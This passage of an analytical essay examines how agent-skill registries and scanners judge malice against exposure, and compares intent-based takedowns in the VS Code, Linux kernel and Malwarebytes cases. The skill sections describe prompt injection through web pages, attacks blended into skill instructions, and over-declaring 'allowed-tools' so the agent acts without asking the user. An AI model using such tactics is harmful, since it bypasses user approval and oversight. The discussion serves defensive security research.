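Two researchers checked their results by reviewing 20 repositories drawn at random from the flagged set. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both reviewers judged the other 18 benign. If a share *p* of the flagged repositories were malicious, the chance of finding none in a sample of 18 would be (1 − *p*)^18, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 15%. The researchers could therefore be 95% confident that at least 85% of the flagged repositories would look benign to a reviewer.

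This is good evidence about false positives, because two tools had given every one of these skills a serious flag. It is much weaker support for the 0.52% figure. Even if about 440 of the 2,887 cases were malicious, a sample of 18 might include none of them. The two missing repositories also matter, since someone may have removed them for being malicious.

The study does not show how many attacks the method would miss. Measuring that would have required running known malicious skills through the same steps, but the researchers could not find the labelled collections that earlier studies had promised. They also left out ClawHub, the registry that the ClawHavoc attackers used. Exempting security tools makes sense because they cause many false alarms, but an attacker can also describe a malicious project as a security tool.

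The language model received at most 200 lines from SKILL.md and the README and 100 lines from each of three other files, so it could not have detected harmful code elsewhere in the project. About a third of the repositories contained no code, so for those it received mostly documentation.

An attacker can also build a convincing project. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is shared by methods that compare phone apps with their descriptions. Faking a whole project takes more work than faking a description, but AI coding tools have made it easy. Attackers can buy popularity too, in the form of stars, which GitHub users give to projects they approve of. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) examines 18,617 repositories that had fake-star campaigns.

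An attacker can sometimes take over a real project's reputation. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories whose addresses a stranger could have claimed, and registries were still sending users to them for more than a hundred skills. One of the repositories had 159 stars. The researchers kept the account names reserved so nobody else could take them.

The metadata score may add little even when the metadata is genuine. Repositories with flagged skills looked much like 1,500 others that the researchers picked at random from the same registries.

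The method also doesn't detect carelessness. The weather skill that prints its key would fit a weather project, so a reviewer who relied on that match would clear it along with the sound skills. The researchers describe the score as a way to decide which flagged skills to examine first, and at about one US cent per case, it is cheap enough for that.

### Separate scores for threat and exposure

Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026, leaving out the most popular skills and those that nobody used. A language model read every file in each skill for signs of malice and exposure. The researchers also ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, whether or not anything in the files looked suspicious.

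The exposure score rises with a skill's reach and with features that extend that reach in an agent, such as memory or self-modification. About half the skills scored zero, many of them style guides and other written advice. The table compares the verdict on malice with the level of exposure.

| Verdict | Low exposure | Medium | High or critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 1,306 | 5,971 |
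| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 109 | 132 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 206 | 206 |
| Total | 3,658 | 1,030 | 1,621 | 6,309 |

Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict and 315 were suspicious or malicious. A registry that screened only for malice would pass about four out of five of the skills that could do the most damage. Pandey and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a skill that reads a report on the user's computer, takes an access token from the environment and sends the report to an outside service. A legitimate reporting tool has to do all of this, but the user still needs to know where the report goes and what else the token gives access to.

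No suspicious or malicious skill had low exposure. This seems natural, since a skill that can reach nothing has little to steal, but the scoring method may have contributed. One model looked for signs of hostile intent and of exposure in a single reading, so judging a skill hostile may have made it more likely to rate the skill's exposure as serious.

Openly published offensive tools made up about a third of the 345 skills with any sign of a threat. Excluding them leaves roughly 230 skills, or 3.6% of the sample. A registry that bans such tools and one that accepts them could therefore report quite different amounts of "malicious" content from the same set of skills.

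The threat verdicts come mostly from reading the files. Reading flagged 303 skills as threats and the sandbox runs flagged 44, with only 11 in common. The sandbox runs added much more to the exposure findings, flagging 708 skills that reading had missed.

### How reliable the verdicts are

To check whether the 1,306 benign skills included undetected attacks, Pandey and colleagues drew 140 skills at random from all those with a benign verdict. Reviewers read every file in these 140 skills and found no missed threats.

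The calculation is the same as for the 18 repositories. If a share *p* of the benign skills were really threats, the chance of finding none in 140 would be (1 − *p*)^140. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/140) = 1 − 0.979 = 0.021

With 95% confidence, at most about 2.1% of the skills judged benign were threats. That could still be as many as 126 skills, compared with the 338 that the scanner flagged.

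The bound is looser for high-exposure skills, which matter most. They made up 22% of the benign group, so a random sample of 140 would contain only about 31 of them. Finding no threats among 31 skills gives an upper bound of 9%, or about 120 of the 1,306.

The result also depends on the lead reviewer's decisions to reject two apparent threats that other reviewers had reported. One was a supposed device fingerprint (a code that identifies a particular computer), which turned out to be a random number that the skill had generated. Counting one of the two as real would have raised the bound from 2.1% to 3.3%.

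The researchers had not finished reviewing the flagged skills when they wrote the paper, so they give no figure for precision. They scanned 89 skills a second time, and the verdict stayed the same for 84%. Most of the changes involved skills close to a cut-off, but two skills went from benign to flagged.

Metano Labs, which employs three of the five researchers, built and runs the scanner. The researchers say that no outside party evaluated it. They keep the scoring rubric and prompts private and do not release verdicts on individual skills, so other researchers cannot reproduce the table. One publisher accounts for 266 of the skills, so a single error about that publisher's template could affect many of them.

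Moderate errors in the verdicts would not close the gap between 1,306 and 315. But the hand-reading and the repeat scans tested only the verdicts on malice, not the accuracy of the exposure scores.

### What authors declare

Skill authors could make exposure easier to judge by listing what their skills need. The standard format has one field that looks suitable, "allowed-tools", which Agent Skills defines as an optional and experimental list of tools that are "pre-approved to run".

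Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the guide to its coding agent Claude Code, explains that the field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user, until the user sends another message. Tools that aren't listed stay available under the user's normal settings. Claude Code has a separate "disallowed-tools" field for removing tools, but it is not part of the common standard.

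Few skill authors use the standard field. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, 770 (12.7%) declared at least one tool. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, found similar shares among skills for software engineering, with 15.0% on skills.sh and 12.5% in developers' own projects.

Most of the declarations were also inaccurate. Of the 770 skills, 457 (59%) left out at least one kind of capability that their files seemed to contain, 304 (39%) listed at least one that they did not seem to need, and some did both. Only 166 declarations (22%) matched their skills' files. Skills most often left out shell commands and network access, and most often listed file reading unnecessarily. The comparison did not cover credentials, because the field has no way to declare them.

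An author gains nothing by leaving tools off the list, though the omission might look like an attempt to hide something. The skill can still use the unlisted tools, and the agent may ask the user's permission first. An attacker would do better to list too many tools, because the agent would then use them without asking.

An incomplete declaration is only weak evidence that a skill is malicious. Nearly all of the 770 authors are presumably honest, so about 59% of honest declarations leave something out. Even if every malicious declaration did too, incomplete declarations would be only about 1.7 times as common among malicious skills as among honest ones (1 ÷ 0.59). On ClawHub, where 88% of declarations were incomplete, the ratio could not be much above 1.1.

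Scanners still sometimes treat a mismatch between a skill's declared scope and its behaviour as a sign of malice. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led detectors to block benign skills, and 345 of them concerned a supposed mismatch. In 18% of these 345, the skill's author had not declared any permissions. In another 39%, the mismatch was wrong or poorly supported. For example, Cisco's scanner reported that a skill used the command shell without declaring it, but the author had declared a restricted form of shell access that the scanner did not recognise.

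### Judging capability instead of intent

Pandey and colleagues argue that a registry should examine what a skill could do, whether or not it seems hostile. A reviewer can estimate this from the files before anyone runs the skill, without guessing the author's motives. If a careless author and a thief publish identical weather skills, both skills put the same key at risk and should get the same exposure score.

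Skills written in good faith can also do harm. The agent may make a mistake, or hostile text on a web page may mislead it. Someone may tamper with software that the skill downloads. Of the 2,871 skills that relied on other software, 2,830 did not pin the version of at least one component, so a later release could change what the skill does even if its author changes nothing. In each case, the damage depends on how much the skill can access.

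However, judging skills by capability alone flags most of the useful ones. Seven in ten of the skills that Pandey and colleagues scanned had at least one elevated capability, and half could run shell commands. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorted the permissions that real skills need by how much protection each requires, and put three-quarters of them in the classes "dangerous" and "system". Writing a file counts as "dangerous" and calling another company's online service as "system", so every weather skill that fetches a forecast this way would need a "system" permission.

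Detectors already make many errors of this kind. Yang and colleagues traced 36% of the false-positive findings to skills that read credentials, settings or other local data. Almost half of these findings involved ordinary use of a service. One detector blocked a phone-calling skill because the skill sent its API key to the company that had issued the key.

A high exposure score is also a poor test for malice. In Pandey and colleagues' study, 93% of the skills with a suspicious or malicious verdict had high or critical exposure, but so did 22% of the benign ones. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the base rate from Liu and colleagues, fewer than 1% of those with high or critical exposure would be malicious.

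A warning that appears on a large share of skills soon loses its effect, even if, as supporters of exposure scoring can argue, it is meant to tell users what they are accepting rather than to accuse anyone. Pandey and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people learn to ignore repeated security warnings. When Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's published reports, NVIDIA's SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills, advice that few people could follow and still get much use from the registry.

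Reviewers can narrow the search by looking for dangerous combinations. In the sample, 397 skills could both read credentials and use the network. In a separate count, 628 combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Pandey and colleagues consider these groups small enough for people to read. They are in this sample, but the larger group makes up 10% of it. At the same rate, a registry the size of ClawHub in May 2026 would have about 6,700 such skills to read.

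A registry could also limit what skills can do instead of only describing it. Pan and colleagues propose that each skill come with a list of permissions, as Android apps do, and that the agent's software block any action outside the list. They tested their system with three agents on 50 skills to which an earlier team had added attacks. The success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for attacks that blended into the skill's normal instructions, and from 36.7% to 18.0% for more obvious ones.

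The system achieved this without judging anyone's intent, but the researchers wrote the permission lists from clean versions of the skills, before the attacks were added. A registry would lack that advantage, because a malicious author would write both the skill and its list, and could include whatever permissions the theft required. Enforcement also reduced one agent's success rate on legitimate tasks from 97.6% to 78.0%, while the other two agents did as well as before.

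An enforced list would at least make declarations more informative. A weather skill would have to request access to the user's other passwords before it could read them, and a reviewer could ask why it needed them. But authors would probably request more access than they need, as they did on Android, so an excessive request would not prove bad intent either.

Whether a capability is excessive also depends on what the user asks for. *SkillScope* (2026) defines an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or the task does not need it, so the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. A weather skill needs its key to fetch tomorrow's forecast, but not to convert a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. An exposure score cannot make this distinction, because the registry calculates it before any user makes a request.

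## What happens when registries and vendors act on judged intent

Registries and security companies often remove a program and ban its author because they believe the author meant harm. A registry that only scored exposure would never have to accuse anyone. Three disputes are documented well enough to compare what the accusers knew with what came out later. They concern a colour theme, a university's contributions to Linux and a rival company's security software.

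### Microsoft and the Material Theme extensions

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is a free code editor from Microsoft. Users install add-ons called extensions from an online marketplace, much as agent users install skills from a registry. Material Theme, one of the most popular extensions, changed the editor's colours. It had nearly four million installations when Microsoft removed it on 26 February 2025, according to SC Media's *VS Code theme with nearly 4M installs removed*.

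Two security researchers, Amit Assaraf and Itay Kruk, had reported it. They were scanning the marketplace with AI tools when they found heavily obfuscated code, apparently able to run commands, in a file for showing release notes, according to *Microsoft apologizes for removing VSCode extensions used by millions*, Digitpatrox's copy of a BleepingComputer report. They reasoned that a theme should consist only of static settings files and run no code, according to Techzine. The obfuscated code also mentioned usernames and passwords, and the package included a tool for starting other programs.

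This was a good reason to investigate. A theme has no obvious need for any of these things, and CHABADA and its successors looked for the same kind of mismatch between purpose and behaviour in phone apps. But nobody had published evidence that the theme sent data to an attacker. Koi's *A Wolf in Dark Mode*, which made the accusation, cited "multiple red flags indicating malicious intent" and also suggested that someone had compromised a software library the theme relied on. If so, the theme's author was a victim of the attack. Koi, which later reported ClawHavoc, ended the article by promoting its own product for managing such risks.

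Microsoft's security staff examined the extension and agreed with the researchers. *VS Code Material Theme is Not a Malware* (Huli, 2025) reproduces a public comment in which a member of the VS Code team explained that the removal was "only about potential malicious intent". That was a judgement about the author. The marketplace's official notice mentioned only the obfuscated code and the unreasonable dependencies, which anyone could check in the package.

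Microsoft uninstalled the theme from users' machines, banned its developer, Mattia Astorino, and took down all his extensions, which had about 13 million installations in total. Astorino wrote that the decision "destroyed 10 years of reputation and trust". SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious* reports that he also complained that Microsoft had never contacted him, before or after the ban. When he uploaded new versions, Microsoft removed those too.

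The accusation spread to organisations that had not investigated it themselves. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, listed five of Astorino's extensions as "indicators of compromise" in an alert and recommended removing them immediately, although it acknowledged that the code's exact function was unclear. Open VSX, a separate registry, held a version of Material Theme from before the obfuscation. A contributor to the Eclipse Foundation's *Equinusocio's Material Theme removed from VSCode Store* had read part of that version and thought it looked normal, but still suggested blocking it or adding a warning.

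Astorino had an innocent explanation for each sign. He said he had obfuscated the code to protect it after deciding to stop publishing the source. The process had included an outdated library for displaying release notes, which contained the words "username" and "password" because it could log in to an online service. The tool for starting programs belonged to a script he used to build the icon theme, and he had left it in the published package by mistake. Part of this was already public, since users had asked about the obfuscation in August 2024 and Astorino had announced plans for paid extensions that month.

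On 12 March, two weeks after the removal, Microsoft restored his account and apologised. Scott Hanselman, a vice president, wrote that the themes had set off several of Microsoft's internal malware indicators and that "our investigation came to the wrong conclusion". He promised a clearer policy on obfuscated code and changes to the company's scanners and investigations.

The researchers did not fully withdraw their claim. Assaraf told BleepingComputer that the extension had contained malicious code, but that its publisher had no malicious intent and Microsoft had acted too fast. Koi added a note thanking the publisher for removing the "malicious dependency", though Huli found no published evidence that the dependency was malicious. Astorino had completely rewritten the extensions by the time they returned, so the safety of the new versions proves little about the old ones. But everyone involved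 now agrees that he had no malicious intent, which Microsoft had given as its reason for removing the extensions.

Huli thinks Microsoft was right to remove the theme while in doubt, but should have stressed that it had not confirmed any malware. That seems a fair view of the decision to stop distribution. Banning the author and taking down his other extensions without asking him anything is harder to defend, since he could have explained the login code and the build script in an email.

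Microsoft also had reason to worry about acting too slowly. Tech Monitor describes an extension containing ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had reported it, but it stayed available for several months, and its publisher released five more versions with the same ransomware.

### The University of Minnesota and the Linux kernel

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used two invented names to send patches (small code changes) to the developers of the Linux kernel. They wanted to find out whether they could slip flaws into the kernel by presenting them as minor repairs. They called such changes "hypocrite commits", a commit being a change recorded in a project's history. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, investigated the following year. *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust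 Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) describes five patches.

- One was meant to be flawed, but the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked, so their change was valid. A maintainer (a developer responsible for part of the kernel) accepted it.
- Maintainers recognised another as invalid and rejected it.
- A reviewer spotted the error in a third and explained how to correct it, apparently believing that the sender was a beginner.
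- A maintainer also found the fourth incorrect and suggested a better approach. The sender apologised for bothering the developers.
- The fifth was an ordinary repair that a researcher had sent under a false name by mistake. Maintainers ignored it because by then they knew the name was false. It was "James Bond".

The board concluded that review had worked, because maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. But three flawed patches are a small sample, and *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, by destinyland, quotes the news site LWN as noting that the planted bug was not always the reason maintainers rejected them. Reviewers can also find an error without recognising that the sender is deceiving them. Two of the reviewers responded with helpful corrections, and the apology would have strengthened the impression that the sender was an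 honest novice.

The researchers published their paper in November 2020 and drew criticism for experimenting on people without their consent. On 6 April 2021, another developer at the university sent five poor patches from a separate project, which used an experimental tool to search for bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected that the experiment had resumed. The sender denied it, but on 20 April Kroah-Hartman asked the community to reject everything from the university's email addresses. The next day he proposed removing 190 of the university's earlier changes until someone had reviewed them again.

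The evidence for bad faith was the university's earlier deception and the low quality of the new patches. The deception made suspicion reasonable, but careless authors also write bad patches. On 22 April, Cook (2021) wrote on the kernel mailing list, on behalf of the Linux Technical Advisory Board, that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to be in good faith. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes the April patches as superfluous and poor but honest. It names four patches from August 2020, which were flawed or intended to be flawed, as the only deceptive ones. The university was an interested party, but the board's findings agree with its account.

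The board and other developers re-reviewed 435 commits connected with the university. The table shows what they found.

| Result of the re-review | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | 80.2% |
| Incorrect and still needing a fix | 39 | 9.0% |
| Incorrect but already fixed or reversed | 25 | 5.7% |
| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 | 2.8% |
| Older than the research group | 9 | 2.1% |
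| Incorrect and removed at the author's request | 1 | 0.2% |

The 39 include the one accepted patch from the deception study. Its code was valid, but the kernel does not take contributions under false names. That leaves 64 commits, or about 15%, in which authors made mistakes in good faith. Nobody did a matching review of other contributors' work, so it is impossible to tell whether 15% is unusually high. The figure does show that treating a flawed patch from this university as a sign of malice would have been misleading.

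Most of the burden fell on people who had not deceived anyone. More than 80 developers helped with the review and repairs, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The university's other students and staff could not contribute while the ban lasted, and years of their work came under suspicion. The review did benefit users, because it led to fixes for several dozen real errors.

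The ban on university addresses also would not have stopped the deceptive patches, which had come from Gmail accounts. But it put pressure on the university, which withdrew the paper on 26 April and published the details of what its researchers had done.

Developers still disagreed about whether the ban was fair. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, objected on the mailing list that the deception was confined to 2020. Some commenters on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) blamed Kroah-Hartman for presuming bad faith. One noted that the board wanted researchers to trust developers not to damage the researchers' reputations over mistakes, but had recommended nothing to ensure this. Another replied that the April patches were so poor that reviewers could not tell them from sabotage, and that a research group should check its work before sending it.

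The second reader's argument would justify a ban without any finding about motive. A project can refuse a contributor who repeatedly wastes reviewers' time and lift the ban once the quality improves. The board took a similar approach to the code. It tried to establish the intent behind each flawed patch, but wanted developers to remove flawed patches "regardless of intent". It also recommended that the university review patches internally before submitting them.

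### When a blocked company can sue

A software company can sue a security vendor that it thinks has wrongly labelled its product. In the United States, much depends on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. It also protects companies that help people block material. One clause covers a service that, in good faith, restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A second clause covers anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict such material, and it does not mention good faith.

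The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, applied the second clause to security software in *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009). Zango offered free videos and games to people who agreed to receive advertising. Kaspersky's software classified Zango's program as adware and blocked it, and Zango sued for the damage to its business. The court ruled that Kaspersky was immune because it supplied a tool for blocking material that it or its users considered objectionable, so the court did not have to decide whether the label was right. One judge, Raymond Fisher, agreed with the outcome but warned that a company could abuse such broad immunity to block a competitor.

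Enigma, which sells security software, later accused its competitor Malwarebytes of doing this. According to Enigma's complaint, Malwarebytes did not object to Enigma's products from 2008 until October 2016, then began labelling them "malicious", "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma alleged that this was retaliation for a lawsuit it had brought against a Malwarebytes affiliate.

The trial judge, Edward Davila, dismissed the case in 2017. Fenwick's *Malwarebytes Obtains Section 230 Win* reports his view that the second clause does not require good faith. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the immunity does not cover blocking decisions "driven by anticompetitive animus". The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes' appeal.

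In the Ninth Circuit, a vendor remains immune if it blocks a program because it honestly, even if mistakenly, considers the program objectionable. It can lose that immunity if it blocks the program to harm a competitor. A court may therefore have to infer the vendor's intent, with many of the same difficulties the vendor faced in judging the program. Goldman, in *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help*, criticises the 2019 ruling for treating competition as grounds for suspecting a bad motive. Security companies often compete with the makers of programs they label, so the exception could affect many cases.

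### Whether "malicious" is a fact or an opinion

Losing immunity does not make a vendor liable. Enigma still had to show that Malwarebytes had broken a law. Its main claim was false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, which required a false statement of fact. Davila dismissed the case again, reasoning that the labels were only opinions.

In 2023 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision by two votes to one in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*. Judge Clifton (2023) wrote for the majority that "malicious" and "threat" are closer to statements of fact when a security company applies them to a competitor's software, and that a reasonable user would take them to mean malware. Relying on dictionary definitions, he wrote that malware "necessarily implies" that someone created the software intending to gain unauthorised access to a computer for a nefarious purpose.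 He thought evidence could prove or disprove such a claim.

The majority, by contrast, considered "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a statement of fact, so Enigma could not base its false-advertising claim on it. The middle categories that antivirus companies invented for ambiguous software therefore give them some legal protection and are also fairer to the software's author.

Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented. He argued that all three labels describe "a spectrum of digital features with no verifiable line", and that the decision would discourage security companies from warning users, because a court might later disagree with their classification.

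Each side has a point. Whether an author meant to steal is a question of fact, even when it is hard to prove. But specialists often disagree about what counts as malware, as Microsoft and F-Secure do over hacking tools. For an openly described hacking tool, the dispute may be about the definition, which more evidence about the program would not resolve. The majority had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the labels were false.

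On 6 June 2024, Judge Davila refused to dismiss the remaining claims in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024), although Goldman, in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, had expected the trial court to dismiss the case a third time. Malwarebytes had argued that its labels were part of how its product worked, not advertising. Tushnet (2024) explains in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* that the court thought the labels might count as advertising because a free version allegedly displayed them beside an "Upgrade Now" button.

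Malwarebytes also argued that it had published its definitions, so reasonable customers would not take "threat" to mean malware, but the court did not end the case on that basis. Enigma alleged that hundreds of its users had complained after seeing the labels, that some clearly thought its products were malware, and that customers had cancelled orders and asked for refunds. By then the companies had been in court for at least seven years, and no judge or jury had decided whether the labels were accurate.

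These rulings do not apply directly to agent skills. The Lanham Act claim depended on commercial advertising, and a registry that puts a warning on a stranger's free skill is not usually promoting a rival product. The skill's author might have to sue for defamation instead. But registries have the same problem with definitions, because a user who does not know that ClawHub uses "suspicious" only to advise reviewing a skill may well read the label as an accusation.

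### Rules about motive and rules about conduct

ClawHub has used both community reports and automated verdicts. In early 2026, according to OpenClaw's documentation, any signed-in user could report a skill, and the registry automatically hid a skill after more than three people reported it. Moderators could then restore or delete the skill and ban its publisher, and they could also ban people who abused the reporting system. The threshold helped the registry act quickly when it had few moderators, but four mistaken or hostile users could hide an honest skill until a moderator reviewed it.

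From February, the registry also acted on automated verdicts, which authors could dispute. Its warnings on suspicious skills affect far more authors than its blocks on malicious ones. Koc and colleagues report that 56.3% of the 25,504 skills rated suspicious at the end of May were flagged by only one scanner, SkillSpector.

If authors asked for a review of one suspicious skill in ten, and each review took ten minutes, reviewers would need about 425 hours, which is more than ten working weeks for one person, before counting new skills. A registry that warns on more than a third of its skills therefore needs either many reviewers or warnings that explain the problem specifically enough for authors to fix it themselves.

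Since 2024, administrators of the Python Package Index have been able to quarantine a project while they investigate it. Nobody can install a quarantined project and its owner cannot change it, but the files remain, and the administrators can restore it. They had quarantined about 140 projects by the end of that year. They removed all but one, which contained obfuscated code in breach of the index's rules. This case began much like the Material Theme case, but the administrators asked the owner to fix the code instead of imposing a ban. The owner fixed it, and they released the project.

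Google's Chrome Web Store, which distributes browser extensions, has banned obfuscated code since 2018. Developers may shrink their code in standard ways but may not disguise what it does. When Google announced the rule, it reported that more than 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it blocked contained obfuscated code. Without the share among honest extensions, this figure doesn't show how strongly obfuscation suggests malice. Google can still refuse an unreadable extension, whether its developer is hiding a theft or protecting a trade secret. The store also requires developers to disclose how they handle users' data, so an undisclosed transfer breaks its rules whatever the motive.

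Microsoft's marketplace had no such ban when it removed Material Theme, and Astorino pointed out that its terms allowed obfuscated and closed-source code. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025), published three months after the apology, advises publishers against obfuscation, especially in themes and icons, because it makes false alarms more likely and can slow review. Microsoft also planned to tell users when an extension contained obfuscated code. It was adding a check that would block the release of extensions containing passwords or keys, which would catch a careless author's mistake before publication without accusing the author of anything.

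| Registry | Main rules about conduct | Response to suspected malware | Way back for an honest author |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Warnings for poor disclosure or excessive authority | Blocks the skill, and moderators can ban the publisher | Report a false positive, or fix the skill and publish it again |
| Python Package Index | No obfuscation to hide what code does | Quarantine, then removal | Administrators can restore the project intact |
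| Chrome Web Store | No obfuscated code, and disclosure of data use | Removal, and disabling in users' browsers | Appeal, or fix and resubmit |
| VS Code Marketplace (June 2025) | Advice against obfuscation | Removal, forced uninstall and, if needed, a ban | Restored by Microsoft in the Material Theme case |

The line between judging conduct and judging intent is not always clear. ClawHub, for example, based its malicious verdict on the browser tool for getting past anti-bot defences on what the tool openly does, not on a hidden motive. Rules about conduct also need interpretation, since someone has to decide when compressed code becomes disguised code. But an author who breaks such a rule can usually see why and correct the fault, whereas an author accused of bad intent has to prove they had none.

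Human review was not enough to prevent Microsoft's mistake, since its researchers had examined Material Theme and reached the wrong conclusion. Under Microsoft's 2025 process, security engineers check certain automated detections by hand before removing an extension, and experts examine extensions that users report. As Microsoft describes it, the process still has no step for asking the publisher to explain suspicious code, the omission Astorino had complained about.

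### What the known cases reveal about error rates

These cases don't show how often registries accuse honest authors. Microsoft had to answer for its treatment of Material Theme because millions of people used it and its developer protested in public. The author of a skill with a dozen users might give up. The registries that removed the 157 skills reported by Liu and colleagues faced no comparable protest, although Yang and colleagues later judged 34 of those skills benign. Successful attacks can also go unnoticed, so the published cases leave out some false accusations and some missed attacks.

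The registries' own figures don't show how often their judgments are wrong. Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code by June 2025 and removed 110 of them. Its reviewers did not uphold every suspicion, but some of the 110 removals could have been mistakes, and some of the other 26 extensions could have been missed attacks. The Python Package Index cleared one of about 140 quarantined projects. That figure has the same weakness, because the administrators who quarantined the projects also decided whether to clear them.

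Outside counts of malicious extensions can differ greatly from a registry's own. In 2024, Assaraf, Kruk and a colleague reported nearly 1,300 VS Code extensions containing malicious code, about twelve times as many as Microsoft removed in the first five months of 2025. Microsoft may have missed many malicious extensions, or the researchers may have used a much lower threshold for calling code malicious. To measure its error rate, a registry could have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of its removals, with access to the developers' explanations, and a random sample of the reports it dismissed.

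### Fast removal, neutral holds and requests to fix

Removing a suspicious skill at once protects people who would otherwise have installed it. If the skill is honest, its author loses users and reputation, and its users lose a tool. Suppose that *p* is the chance that the skill is malicious, *h* is the harm that removal would prevent if it is, and *c* is the cost of removing it if it is honest. Removal does more good than harm on average when:

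*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*)

If an attack would do nine times as much damage as a wrongful removal, the registry should remove a skill once the chance of malice passes 10%. At that threshold, nine in ten affected authors would be innocent. It may be acceptable to remove all ten skills without accusing anyone, but not to publicly call all ten authors malicious.

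Much of *c* comes from the accusation. If a registry only marks the skill as temporarily unavailable, and this harms an honest author a tenth as much while protecting users equally well, the threshold falls to about 1.1%. (These ratios are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.) The registry can then demand stronger evidence before it uninstalls existing copies, bans the publisher or tells the public that the skill was malicious. Microsoft removed the Material Theme extension, uninstalled existing copies, banned the publisher and spoke publicly of "potential malicious intent" at about the same time, although its evidence justified only the removal.

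Holds also have drawbacks. A hold that only blocks new installations doesn't protect people who already have the skill, and waiting for a full investigation before warning them gives a thief more time to use any stolen keys. Honest authors also wait longer for a definite answer. If a scanner puts thousands of skills from honest authors on hold and reviewers can't clear them quickly, the holds effectively become removals.

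A request to fix the problem works best for careless authors. The author of the weather skill could take a few minutes to delete the line that prints the key, and Astorino said he could have removed the outdated library in 30 seconds. But if the skill stays available until then, it keeps leaking keys. The request also warns a thief, who can make the change, keep the keys already stolen and try a different method in the next version. A registry can reduce these risks by putting the skill on hold until the author fixes it and by telling existing users to replace any key that may have leaked, which is sound advice whether the author was careless or dishonest.

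Corrections also have to reach everyone who received the accusation. When an antivirus company accepts that it has flagged a legitimate program, it typically sends an update that automatically corrects the detection, according to text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026). People who read the accusation in a news story or a government alert get no such update. Three days after Microsoft's apology, Huli wondered how many people had heard about it and whether most still thought the theme was malware.
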